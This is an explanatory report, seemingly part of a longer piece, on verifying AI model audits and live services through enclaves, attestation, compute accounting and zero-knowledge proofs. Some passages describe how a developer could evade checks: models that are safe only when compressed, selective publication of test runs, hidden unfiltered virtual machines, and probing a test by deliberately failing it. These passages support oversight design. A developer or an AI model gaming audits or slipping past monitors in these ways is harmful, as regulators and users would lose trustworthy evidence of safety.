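Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor (GPU), an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need many GPUs working together, and the technology is not limited to one. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs hosted by Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services.

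Pour Demain also recorded the model's hidden layers, so an enclave could allow the kind of inside access that helped to detect lies in the simulated audits while keeping the weights sealed. Because hidden-layer readings reveal more about a model than its answers do, Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

The enclave slowed the test by 33% to 38% when it recorded the hidden layers, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary queries. A GPU in an enclave calculates at nearly full speed, but the computer has to encrypt its messages to and from the GPU. Normally the computer saves the hundreds of instructions needed to produce each piece of text, then replays them with one message. The tool that read the hidden layers required the computer to send the instructions separately, which meant encrypting many more messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool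 could avoid part of this slowdown.

The largest models would need enclaves on several connected machines. The report on the 2024 trial warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model, even if nobody could read the messages.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A double-blind test evaluates the model in the enclave, which may not be the one that customers use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that would let users check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested.

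The auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the scoring code. The developer and the auditor then send their encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test, publishes the overall result and shuts down. A signed record in a public log links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

To serve customers, the developer loads its model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. A user's software can check the enclave's attestation before sending a prompt. Each reply comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. If the reply is dangerous, the user can give the record to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced it.

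Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. These enclaves couldn't use GPUs and had little memory, so the researchers compressed each weight to about 4 bits. The table compares running the compressed model in the enclave with running it on an ordinary processor and with running the uncompressed model on a GPU.

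| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, but it cost about 2.2 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from renting a larger machine, since the enclave could use only part of it. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave, relative to the GPU. Much of the difference between the enclave and the GPU came from running the model without a GPU, and the later tests on protected GPUs had far lower overheads.

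The system also lets a developer compress a model inside an enclave, have the small version audited and serve the large one. A signed record shows that the small version came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. A developer might train a model that is safe only when compressed. Auditing the version that customers use would be more reliable, now that protected GPUs can run much larger models. Every update would still change the hash, so a developer that updates its model weekly would need a new audit each week or a rule for which changes don't require one.

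Amazon both made the enclave technology and ran the computers, so it would not have needed another company's help to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several makers. A sceptic could then believe the result if they trusted any one of the makers. But every enclave would hold the weights and questions, so a fault in any one could expose them.

### Who should hold the machine

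People with physical control of a machine have defeated protections like these. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's security design for its enclaves does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have published such attacks on both AMD's and Intel's systems. Whoever holds the machine might therefore be able to read the other side's secrets or produce a false attestation. Renting the machine from a cloud company helps only if that company is independent of both sides. In the Gemini test, Google's cloud was not independent.

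For a high-stakes test, the two sides could put the machine in a neutral data centre and guard it together with seals and cameras, as arms-control researchers proposed for radiation detectors. If the developer refuses to send its best model to any outside building, the machine could stay at the developer's site in a locked room that neither side can enter alone. This may be easier to agree on, because a stolen model is usually a greater loss than stolen questions, but the regulator would have to keep watching the room while its questions were inside.

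Both sides also need to know which machine they are using. A valid signature shows that a report came from a genuine chip, but that chip could be in somebody's private workshop. They should therefore record the identities of the chips in the guarded room and reject reports from any others. After its audit, Meta similarly limited which processors its system would trust.

### What the score gives away

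An enclave protects the weights and questions only from people who try to read its memory. The result it releases can still leak secrets. If the evaluator's code reports a failure rate to 15 decimal places, those digits can hold about 50 bits of information, enough to smuggle out the number and size of a model's layers. If the code can report only how many of 500 prompts the model failed, there are 501 possible results, which can hold at most 9 bits. Both sides should therefore agree on the exact format of the result when they approve the code.

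A developer could also use the score to learn about the questions. It might submit one normal version of its model and another that deliberately fails every question about explosives. The difference between the two scores would show roughly how many such questions the test contains. After repeating this with enough other subjects, the developer would know what to train for. Limiting the number of tests would prevent this, as would requiring the developer to commit to one version beforehand.

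Repeated tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Suppose 27 equally safe versions each have a 2% chance of failing any given prompt. Each would fail an average of 10 prompts out of 500, but there is more than a 50% chance that at least one would fail four or fewer. If the developer published only that result, the model would seem more than twice as safe as it is, and the attestation would still be valid. An overseer should therefore require every run to appear in the public log.

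In the Gemini test, AVERI received the model's full replies, which reveal more than a score but let people check the judging. If only the score leaves the enclave, nobody can tell if the scoring program mistook a polite refusal for a dangerous answer. The developer may also learn that its model failed 12 prompts but not what they were, so it can't easily fix the model or dispute the result. The evaluator could show the developer a few of the failed prompts and then retire them from the test, but it would then need a steady supply of new ones.

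## Checking a live AI service without reading its users' conversations

A model that passes a sealed test can still do harm if the developer later switches off the filters around it. Suppose a rule requires a chat service to run every request through a biological-weapons filter. An overseer that read every conversation could see which requests the filter missed, but it would collect far more than it needs.

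The overseer can instead check the software that every conversation passes through. An overseer who knows that a server runs a particular program, and that the program can't answer a request without filtering it first, doesn't need to read the requests to confirm that they were filtered.

### An enclave with the safeguards built in

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sets out a design of this kind. The study came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The chat service runs inside a secure enclave and handles each request as follows:

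1. The user's app checks the enclave's attestation, then sends an encrypted request that only the enclave can read.
2. The program in the enclave passes the request through safety filters before the model answers.
3. The program records how much computation the request used, but not what it said. At regular intervals it adds a summary to a tamper-evident log, in which nobody can change or delete an old entry without leaving a trace.
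4. If a filter flags a request, the program sends it to a second protected system, which decides what to do and has privacy rules of its own.

The overseer asks every server for an attestation, reviews the program's source code and reads the log. The service could enforce an age limit in a similar way. An outside identity checker would confirm that a user is old enough, and neither the developer nor the overseer would need to link a user's name to a conversation.

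Companies have already built parts of this for commercial reasons. Gloria Z examines private-AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, which aim to prove to customers that the company can't read their conversations. The services use attested enclaves and encrypted connections, and the companies publish records of their software or ways to audit it. The user's app therefore does much of what an overseer would do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting customers check which program handles their data and where the data go inside it, because otherwise they have to trust the model's owner.

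An overseer would still have to require the filters, the usage log and the second protected system. It might also need stronger security than customers demand. Gloria Z notes that a company gains little from defending its service against a hostile government.

The attestation shows that the server loaded the filter, but not that the filter ran on a particular request. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to record each check. A monitor model judges whether a reply leaks sensitive information, and the enclave signs a statement that links the monitor, the reply and the verdict. If a chat service did the same with its safety filter, the overseer could compare the number of requests with the number of signed verdicts without reading the requests or the verdicts.

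Matching totals would not show that the filter works well. The overseer could test that by sending its own dangerous requests from ordinary accounts and seeing what the service does. The developer couldn't give those requests special treatment unless it could tell which accounts were the overseer's.

### Three questions about a log entry

Suppose the log lists server 12 as having answered 40,000 requests between 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. using an approved model. Gloria Z separates three questions about such a declaration: whether it is accurate, whether the declared software follows the rule, and whether the log includes everything the data centre did.

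Attestation helps with accuracy, and reading the source code shows whether the program follows the rule, but the overseer learns nothing about coverage from either.

One server can run several virtual machines, which are separate software computers that share the same chips, and each attestation describes only one of them. The operator could start a second virtual machine on server 12, load a model with no filters and leave it out of the log. Enclaves keep virtual machines from seeing into each other, so the attestations that the overseer received would all be valid but could not reveal the second machine.

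A small gap in coverage can be enough to train a model. Gloria Z takes a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and supposes that the operator secretly diverts 1% of the work:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second in total

1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ operations a second diverted

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The target of 10²⁴ operations is the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. The study rounds the answer to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. If the hidden work ran at half the chips' full speed, it would take about 231 days. In a data centre ten times larger, a 1% diversion would reach the threshold in 12 days.

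In a year, the 10,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A hidden training run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 0.3% of that, so to rule one out, the overseer would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's capacity. An operator could also break the filter rule without training anything, by using 100 undeclared chips to serve an unfiltered model to selected customers.

### Looking for the missing 1%

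An overseer can't sample work that the operator never declared. But an operator who diverts chips has to explain what those chips were doing, and one way is to overstate the declared work. Rerunning some of that work can expose the overstatement. The overseer picks log entries at random, and a protected computer repeats them with the same model and inputs to check whether the results match.

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calculates how many checks this takes. For about a 95% chance of catching a false entry, the overseer needs 300 checks if 1% of the entries are false, as with tampered chips in a site inspection, and 3,000 if only 0.1% are. The overseer should pick entries in proportion to the computation they claim. Otherwise, the operator could put the whole overstatement into a few very large entries, which choosing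 entries with equal probability would usually miss.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this type for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to inspect. The company hashes its intermediate results as it works and gives the customer the hashes. Afterwards, the customer chooses which pieces of the work an enclave should repeat, and the enclave returns only the outcome of the check. If the company falsified 100 of 1,000 pieces, checking 10 would have about a 65% chance of catching it.

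The recording slowed the training of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 11% to 36%. It also used 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so it would be expensive for a large service.

Repeating a calculation doesn't always give an identical result, because computers can round numbers differently, so Jin and colleagues accept small differences. When they checked a model's answers using a low-precision number format, they had to accept differences large enough for an attacker to exploit. A more precise format made the errors at least a thousand times smaller. Cankaya argues that exact matches are possible without slowing the service if the operator records details such as the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

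The main drawback of reruns for users is that somebody has to keep their conversations. A service that deletes each prompt immediately can't produce it a month later for a check. Reruns can also leak information to the overseer. A dishonest checking device could cause a fault on purpose, and Cankaya points out that each fault can pass on one bit, so the two sides would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

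Meters on the building's power and network cables don't require anyone to store conversations. Training and answering questions produce different patterns of electricity use and network traffic, so a meter might reveal work missing from the log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to disguise their work, and no published study reports how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Normal variation in a busy service could also easily hide a 1% diversion.

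Finer measurements would catch more, but they would also leak more information. Gloria Z warns that someone who knows when a person sent a request might use the timing and volume of traffic to identify that person. Counters inside the chips could show how much work each chip did, but researchers have used similar counters to extract secrets from enclaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that chip meters suitable for governance still need research and development.

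The overseer can also use a memory challenge to test what a chip holds in its memory. The overseer asks for a quick calculation on a randomly chosen part of the data the operator says is loaded. By Cankaya's figures, a server reads its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A late answer suggests that the data were somewhere else.

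A similar challenge can show that a chip is idle. The overseer fills all the free memory with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden model, and then asks for random parts of the data back. Filling the fast memory takes tens of minutes and filling the disks takes hours, so the operator couldn't allow this often on a busy server. The amount of free memory might also reveal roughly how large the declared model is. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

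An operator that lied when facing several of these checks would have to make its account agree with all of them. Gloria Z hopes this would be hard enough to deter cheating, but lists coverage among the problems without a settled design.

### Checking on site or at a neutral data centre

A national regulator might be willing to trust the chip makers behind an attestation, but two rival governments probably wouldn't be if the makers were all based in one of their countries. Cankaya proposes adding equipment to existing data centres so that neither government has to trust the other's chips.

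In this system, a device called a network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and hashes it. The overseer receives only the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, so it is simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

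Later, the overseer picks some of the hashes, and the operator puts the matching data into a guarded, offline room in the same building. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the overseer and one by a third party. Each set reruns the work, and a result leaves the room only if the results from all the sets match. The users' conversations never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

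In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues also rely on commitments and random checks, but would send the selected data to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together.

| | MIRI working paper | Oxford report |
|---|---|---|
| How the operator commits to its data | Taps on network cables | Enclaves in existing chips, or new network equipment |
| Where the checks take place | A guarded room at each site | A neutral data centre |
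| Trust in chips | Each side relies on its own | The enclave version relies on the chip makers |
| Main danger to secrets | A leak from any of many rooms | A leak from one place that holds many operators' data |

A single neutral site would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre. Cankaya acknowledges this and asks whether governments might prefer a few shared rooms, since leaking even a few bits to the overseer could matter. The on-site design has an advantage for users, because their conversations stay with the company that already handles them.

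Nobody has yet built either system in full. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the network equipment with as little as several months of focused work. However, they judge that governments can't yet verify an agreement to regulate data centres' computations, but could with five years of serious effort. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The working paper is a draft and includes an invitation for experts to find its mistakes.

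### What providers offered by late 2026

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It considered 15 of them deployable. The ratings for the methods that matter most here were much less even:

| Method | Rating | Providers that offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request and reply | Deployable | All four |
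| Filtering the model's output | Deployable | All four |
| Running the model in an attested enclave | Two to three years away | Google, in part |
| Signing a certificate that links each reply to its input and model | Five to ten years away | None |
| Measuring the power used by each request | Speculative | None |

A "deployable" rating means that a provider already uses the underlying technology, not that an overseer could rely on it. All four companies count tokens for billing, for example, but an overseer would have to trust them to report every bill. Google rented out enclaves, but customers using Gemini in the ordinary way could not get an attestation for its replies. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a powerful state that ran the service itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the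 same rating.

The study used documents from May 2026 and did not cover Microsoft. According to Bicakci, a Microsoft Azure service runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. An overseer could compare that list with the attestations.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse without showing conversations to the company's staff. It is meant for business customers whose prompts OpenAI has promised not to retain. The existing filters for these customers judged each exchange separately, so they could miss a danger that appears only across several. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

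The conversations stay on the customer's machines. In a version that OpenAI was still developing, they stay on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal that names the type of activity. CDO Magazine reports that OpenAI's staff can't see the content even then. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

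OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* scheduled the system's first rollout and a technical white paper for September. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report them.

Private Safety Processing sends its signals to OpenAI, not to a regulator. A regulator would also need evidence that every request goes through it, which brings back the problem of the undeclared virtual machine. A customer wrongly accused of planning a cyberattack might have to reveal the conversation to clear its name. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

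### When a monitor gets a new purpose

Updates can endanger users by changing what a monitor looks for. For example, a government could persuade the developer to make the biological-weapons filter also look for tax evasion, and later for criticism of officials. The enclave, the log and the second protected system would all still work, and the attestations would still be valid.

Limiting how much the monitor can report doesn't prevent an update from changing what it looks for. A signal that names one of eight types of activity carries at most three bits, but an update could change the third type from "nerve agents" to "strike organisers" without making the signal any larger.

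Cankaya's design lets the overseer recheck old records with new screening software, so a cheating operator has to get past software that doesn't exist yet. But this also increases the risk that a later government could search conversations people had when they were promised a narrower use, much as US officials found a new use for taxpayers' addresses. Deleting the records on a fixed date would limit this risk, but it would also give the overseer less time to discover cheating.

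These dangers are a good reason to hesitate before building such a system, but providers already monitor conversations, often with less protection. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI kept abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's standard period was 90 days. Compared with logs that a company's staff can read, an attested monitor at least lets outsiders find out what it looks for. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the same checks to verify that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

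For this to work, the developer has to publish every version of the monitor in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Each user's app would refuse to connect to an enclave unless the hash in its attestation appeared in the log, so the developer couldn't run a new version unannounced. The log also has to cover the filter's settings and list of topics, since changing those can matter more than changing the program. Publishing the full rules might help people evade the filter, so the developer could publish the topics and let agreed reviewers read the details.

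*KNOX* (2026) shows how to tie a policy to its legal basis. In its design, an enclave works out a policy for which tools an AI system may use for a task, then signs it together with the user's request and the applicable regulations. Replacing the policy later with a more permissive one would invalidate the signature. A similar signature could link a monitor's list of topics to the law that authorises it.

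Publication alone wouldn't stop an update that people object to, so the enclave could also reject any version that lacks the required signatures. The computers in Cankaya's guarded room could check that both the operator and the overseer had signed a program before running it. A company and a government might both want to expand the monitor, but requiring a third signature from a body that represents users would make that harder. Urgent security repairs couldn't wait for all three approvals, so an emergency version could run without them but expire after a week unless all three organisations approved it.

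The developer must also be unable to give one person a different version. If a journalist's app accepts only versions in the public log, a special version made to spy on the journalist would have to appear there. However, the developer could hide a check for the journalist's account number in the version everyone uses, so somebody has to read the source code. The developer could also send the journalist's requests to a server it has tampered with. Gloria Z suggests passing requests through relays that hide who sent them, so that the developer doesn't know which ones to divert.

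Even a public log fails if the developer can show different people different copies of it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this for a log of disclosures. Before any user's data leave the enclave, the system records exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. A second enclave keeps the log and signs it with a key that never leaves that enclave. The user's app checks that the AI service writes to the log signed with that key, and later checks that the log it reads is signed with the same key.

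In a test with AI agents that often used outside services, the recording made tasks only 0.44% slower. But the developer could still hide extra information in a disclosure, for example by encrypting it so that only the developer could read it. Shiina and colleagues assume that a developer would avoid this because the suspicious entry would stay in the log.

A log of this kind would let users see every signal that a safety monitor sent about them, even if they were planning an attack. The service could delay those entries while somebody investigated. The law would then have to set a maximum delay, or the authorities could keep a signal hidden for as long as they liked.

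## Proving a claim with zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves, network taps and guarded rooms all require the two sides to trust equipment. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends the overseer the proof as a file. The overseer can check it on an ordinary computer and learns only that the claim is true. Neither side has to trust a chip maker, but both have to trust the mathematics, the proof software and the program that expresses the claim.

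### From a calculation to a proof

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The two sides then write the check as a program that adds and multiplies whole numbers. These operations cover most of what a language model does, because its layers mainly multiply large grids of numbers. For other steps, the program uses a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair the program used appears in the table.

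An overseer can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that A times B equals C, where each is a grid of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation would take a billion multiplications of single numbers. Instead, the overseer can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. The two results match if C is correct and almost certainly differ if even one number in C is wrong. This method is called Freivalds' algorithm, and proof systems for AI models use more elaborate random tests of the same sort.

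In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to the secret grids without revealing them, and mixes random numbers into whatever it does reveal. The developer can derive r by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the overseer doesn't need to be present to pick it. Changing a number in C would also change r.

Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 7 + 8 makes 3. Sable, a proof system for language models, uses a clock with about 2.1 billion hours. A dishonest developer could try to change a calculation so that a wrong answer wraps around to the same hour as the right one. To prevent this, Solberg (2026) proves in *Sable* that the numbers in each step stay too small to wrap around.

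### Proving a score of at least 90 out of 100

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a hidden model gives the safe answer to at least 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions. On Monday the regulator commits to the questions and the correct answers, so it can't swap in harder ones later. On Tuesday the developer commits to its weights, so it can't train the model on the questions. On Wednesday the regulator sends the developer the test, and the developer checks that it matches Monday's commitment. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer's model is also fixed before the auditor chooses the test.

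The program runs the committed model on each question and records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum is the score. To prove that the score is at least 90 without revealing it, the developer proves that the score minus 90 can be written in four binary digits, which can express only the numbers from 0 to 15. A score of 93 leaves 3, or 0011 in binary. A score of 88 leaves −2, which on Sable's clock is 2,130,706,431 and needs 31 digits.

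| Becomes public | Stays secret |
|---|---|
| The commitment to the weights | The weights |
| The commitment to the test | The questions and correct answers, which only the regulator and the developer know |
| The program, including the model's layout, the number of questions and the pass mark | The model's answers and every step of its calculations |
| The proof, which anyone can check | The exact score |

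*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a bank proves that its approved model produced a credit score. The auditor receives only the proof, a key for checking it, and commitments to the model and the approved inputs.

A developer whose model scores 88 can't produce a valid proof, so the regulator should treat the lack of a proof by an agreed deadline as a failure. The regulator also has to write new questions for the next model, because the developer has now seen these. A double-blind test in an enclave hides the questions from the developer, but this kind of proof can't, because the developer's own machines have to process them.

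### What proofs cost

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. By November, two systems, Sable and FlashProve, could prove the output of large language models on a single GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve as a way for a company to commit to a model and prove that this model produced each response.

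Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For smaller models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proof times for GPT-2, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a new measurement of zkLLM, a system from 2024. The rows below are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the amount of text differ.

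| Model | Parameters | What the developer proves | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 110 | One prediction | 0.6 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| MobileNet-v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One image | 7.8 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Several language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | The main operations only | 41 to 59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
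| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A larger language model | 13 billion | The main operations only | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Solberg |

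A regulator could afford an occasional test at these prices. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving 100 answers of that length would cost $6.40 and take one GPU about two and a half hours. But proving every reply of a busy chat service would take dozens of times as much computing as writing the replies.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights, though each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. It also can't detect that a company has cut a reply short. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random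 choices between words and the point where the reply ends.

Both systems prove what a whole-number version of the model computes, whereas AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from one run to the next. On one collection of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Such differences may matter little for a total score. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, Sable's versions of two other models came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But a proof that the whole-number version refused a dangerous request doesn't show that the original would refuse it, so the developer would have to serve the whole-number version.

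In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving replies from an unmodified service. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet completed the argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

### Proofs, enclaves and spot checks

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, software that organises zero-knowledge proofs into a repeatable audit, and compared full proofs with methods that need less computation. They measured the figures in the first two rows of this table using the 110-parameter model, and took the enclave figures from other researchers' tests of image classifiers.

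| Method | Cost relative to an unchecked answer | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Prove every answer | About 126,000 times | Cryptography |
| Prove 1 answer in 100 | About 1,200 times | Cryptography for the chosen answers and chance for the rest |
| Run the model in an enclave | 1.05 to 2.13 times | The chip maker |

The first figure overstates the overhead of proofs for large models. Such a tiny model takes about five millionths of a second to give an unchecked answer, and the fixed time needed to make any proof is much longer than that. Proving time also barely changed between image classifiers with 0.4 million and 3.5 million parameters, because the software padded them all to the same size. The overheads of 41 to 95 times for large language models are a better guide. Enclaves still add far less overhead, since one slowed ordinary queries to GLM-5.1 by about 5% to 7%.

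Scaramuzza and colleagues also tried proving 1 answer in 1,000, but each run contained only 300 answers. For one model, the checked answers cost less than unchecked ones, which suggests that the software picked none to prove. Their results for 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 are more informative. In those runs, the cost fell roughly in line with the number of proofs.

They recommend full proofs when an auditor wants evidence about a single answer and may need to check it again months later, and enclaves or spot checks for services that handle constant requests. That seems right, but a proof that has to last needs a careful choice of system. The two proof systems they tested rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Both systems also need secret numbers from a setup ceremony. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so outsiders have to be able to watch the ceremony.

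### Proving how a developer trained a model

A proof of training is meant to show that a stated procedure produced a hidden model from a hidden dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers such proofs for models built from decision trees, which are much smaller than language models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. An auditor could therefore ask about a danger that nobody foresaw during training.

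The work of proving a training run grows with every step, because each step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single step for an image classifier. Their own system, zkLLMPoT, proves only how the finished model performs, so the work doesn't depend on the length of training. But it can't show how much computation or which data the developer used to train the model.

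In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only randomly chosen parts of a training run. Nobody has built the system, which would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the procedure. It also declares a limit on the total number of operations.
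2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device on the network separately hashes the messages between machines.
4. The auditor picks steps to check. The developer repeats them from saved weights and proves that randomly chosen numbers are correct and match the hashes.
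5. Each proof adds to a running count of operations, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the count passes the limit.

For each large multiplication it checks, the auditor picks 4,605 numbers from the result. If 1% of the numbers in the result were false, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one were false, the auditor would be very unlikely to catch it.

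Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips round numbers identically every time, so that a repeated step matches its hash. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training. The researchers would instead prove 10 complete steps and run more than 10,000 smaller checks, for about $326,000.

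Checking only the limit on computation could cost $15,000 to $25,000. If a developer ran extra steps, the network device would detect too many messages. If the developer secretly used twice as much data as it declared, about half its steps would contain undeclared examples, so seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step.

These estimates rest on several untested assumptions. The researchers measured the overhead of identical rounding on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs, then applied the result to a model almost sixty times larger. They assumed the speed of the proof software instead of measuring it. They also say that nobody has proved the backward part of training for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic, even with only a million parameters. They call this the riskiest part of the plan, and failure could force them to redesign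 the plan.

The plan also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models involve at least one of these. The researchers hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, if several research communities make progress on 13 open problems. The plan would still depend on the network device, because without it a developer could invent consistent hashes for a training run that never took place.

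### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a result was computed from the files a developer committed to, but not that those files are what the developer says they are. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which a company forges the dataset it commits to, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training does the same. For example, a developer could remove the label "copyrighted" from its training documents, commit to the altered files, and then produce a valid proof that none of them carries that label.

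*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a developer trained only on permitted examples and respected agreed quotas. Someone still has to label honestly which examples are permitted. Publishers could sign the documents they license, and the developer could prove that every document had a valid signature without naming the publishers. The overseer would then have to trust the publishers instead of the developer's labels.

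As with a model tested in an enclave, the committed model may differ from the one in use. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest running the service in an enclave, but that again requires trusting a chip maker. The developer could instead prove that individual replies came from the committed model. A user already has the conversation, so the user's app could check the proof without showing the conversation to anyone else.

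If a proof costs 50 times as much as a reply, proving 1 reply in 1,000 would add about 5% to the computing bill. The app would have to wait until replies arrived before choosing which to check. Otherwise, the developer could use the approved model only when it expected a check. A proof that the right model wrote a reply would not show that a safety filter had examined it, unless the proof also covered the filter.

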